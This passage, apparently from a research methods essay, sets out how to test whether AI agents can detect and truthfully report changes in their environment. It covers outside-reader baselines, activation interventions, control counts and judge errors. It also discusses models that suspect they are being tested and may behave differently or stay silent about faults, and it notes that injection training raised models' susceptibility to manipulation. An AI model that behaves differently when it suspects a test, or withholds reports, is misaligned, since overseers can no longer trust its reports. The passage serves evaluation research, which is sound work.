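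Remarks that the agent volunteers matter most, because a direct question gives it a hint. Researchers can still ask directly without the working agent seeing the question if they copy the run, question the copy and then discard it. They should also ask about changes that did not occur, such as a lost network connection, to detect a tendency to say yes regardless.

If the study trains agents to report changes, it should withhold whole kinds of change from the training data. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues introduced four kinds of change into terminal tasks, so researchers could train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each kind has been held out once. The detectors that Rivera and Africa trained were narrow, which shows that testing on new examples of a familiar kind would not be enough.

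An outside reader would get the same transcript, without the agent's reports, and estimate whether the environment had changed. If the agent's reports and the reader's estimates both have an AUROC of 0.80, the reports may still be useful, but they provide no evidence that the agent draws on anything beyond the text. If the agent reaches 0.90 while the reader stays at 0.80, the agent probably has information that the reader lacks or makes better use of the text. The reader therefore has to be strong. Ferrara recommends using whichever of three readers does best: the same model, a more capable one or a classifier trained for the purpose. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel show why the trained classifier is needed. In earlier experiments, models had seemed to predict labels based on their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better. A baseline that uses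 only the step count is also necessary, since it beat trained confidence in two of Hathidara's environments.

To find out what the reports depend on, which these comparisons don't show, researchers need a candidate signal, such as a pattern of activations that separates changed runs from unchanged ones at the same step. They would then remove it from changed runs and add it to unchanged ones. Suppose agents report a change in 80% of changed runs and 2% of unchanged ones. If removing the signal cuts the first figure to 25% and adding it raises the second to 55%, the reports depend heavily on it. A random disturbance with the same overall effect on the model's output should barely change either figure. Ferrara points out that matching the size of the disturbance isn't enough, because a random pattern of the same size usually does less damage.

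The last link to test is whether agents act on their reports. If an agent reports that /workspace is read-only, it should stop trying to save files there. Researchers can count how often agents drop the failed approach within a few steps of a report, and compare this with agents that met the same change and reported nothing. They can also ask a copy of the agent what it will do next, then compare the answer with what the agent does and with the outside reader's guess. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the models struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs, so the question should cover only the next action. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have some privileged knowledge of how they will behave, but that this ability doesn't simply transfer between tasks.

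An agent's reports may not match its actions. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections, then used injections to push them towards wrong answers to factual questions. The injections succeeded more often on the trained models than on the originals. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The training also reduced that model's score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, so a validation study should check that agents trained to report changes can still do their work.

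The study also needs an agent that is known to succeed. Ferrara fine-tuned one model to report a particular alteration, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly. This showed that the test can detect the ability when a model has it, which makes the other models' failure more informative.

### How many controls are enough

A perfect record on a small number of controls says little about rare errors. If the true false-alarm rate is f and the controls are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n controls is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

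f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

f is about 1% with 300 controls, about 3% with the 100 that Lindsey used, and 9.5% with the 30 that Lederman and Mahowald used for Qwen3-235B.

A false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high. If 1 run in 100 contains a real change and the agent reports 80% of those changes, only about 45% of its reports will be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 controls with no false alarms. Steps within a run don't count as separate controls, because an agent that misreads its surroundings at step 10 will often misread them at step 11. Six runs of 50 steps therefore provide much less evidence than 300 runs.

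Hit rates need large samples too, especially if the study reports them for each kind of change. If an agent catches 80% of 100 changes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Splitting those 100 evenly among four kinds raises the margin for each to about 16 points. Around 250 changed runs of each kind would reduce that margin to about 5 points.

### Unreliable judges

Most researchers use another language model to judge whether an agent's remark counts as a report. If the judge mistakes 2% of ordinary remarks for reports, it would record about six false alarms in 300 unchanged runs with one remark each, even if the agent never raised one. The judge should therefore not know which runs contain a change, a precaution Kraishan took with tool faults, and people should label a sample of both kinds of run to check the judge's decisions.

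Zou and colleagues avoided judges by reading the model's preferred answer directly from its scores for a fixed list of options. This removes errors by judges, but the labels on the options can introduce others. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly reported a disturbance in 30% of normal trials when the ten words were labelled 0 to 9 in order, and in about 87% when the same labels were in random order. A fixed answer format can also reduce detection of real disturbances, which Macar and colleagues found in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B.

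Results can also depend on how researchers score answers that nobody can interpret. In Ferrara's main analysis, which left these answers out, the models did very slightly better than chance. Counting them as "no report" instead shifted the result by 32 times that advantage and put the models below chance. Researchers should choose such scoring rules before they see the data.

### Models that suspect a test

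An agent that suspects it is being tested may reread files and check its assumptions more often than in ordinary work, and so catch more changes. Control runs in which nothing changes can show whether suspicion causes extra false alarms, but they don't correct a hit rate inflated by the extra checking. Suspicion can also lower the hit rate if the agent decides that a fault is part of the exercise and doesn't mention it.

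Such suspicion is common in current models. Fornasiere and colleagues quote reports from Anthropic that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions" and that most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning showed awareness of a grader. A high rate of suspicion in tests doesn't show that a model can recognise a test unless the rate is lower in real use.

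Researchers can reduce the problem by planting realistic changes in copies of real tasks. They can also compare how often the agent checks its assumptions in the study and in ordinary work. Excluding runs in which an agent mentions a test is not enough, because an agent may suspect one without saying so. A better safeguard is to repeat part of the study on ordinary work, using changes operators already know about, such as a scheduled software update or a planned one-hour database outage.
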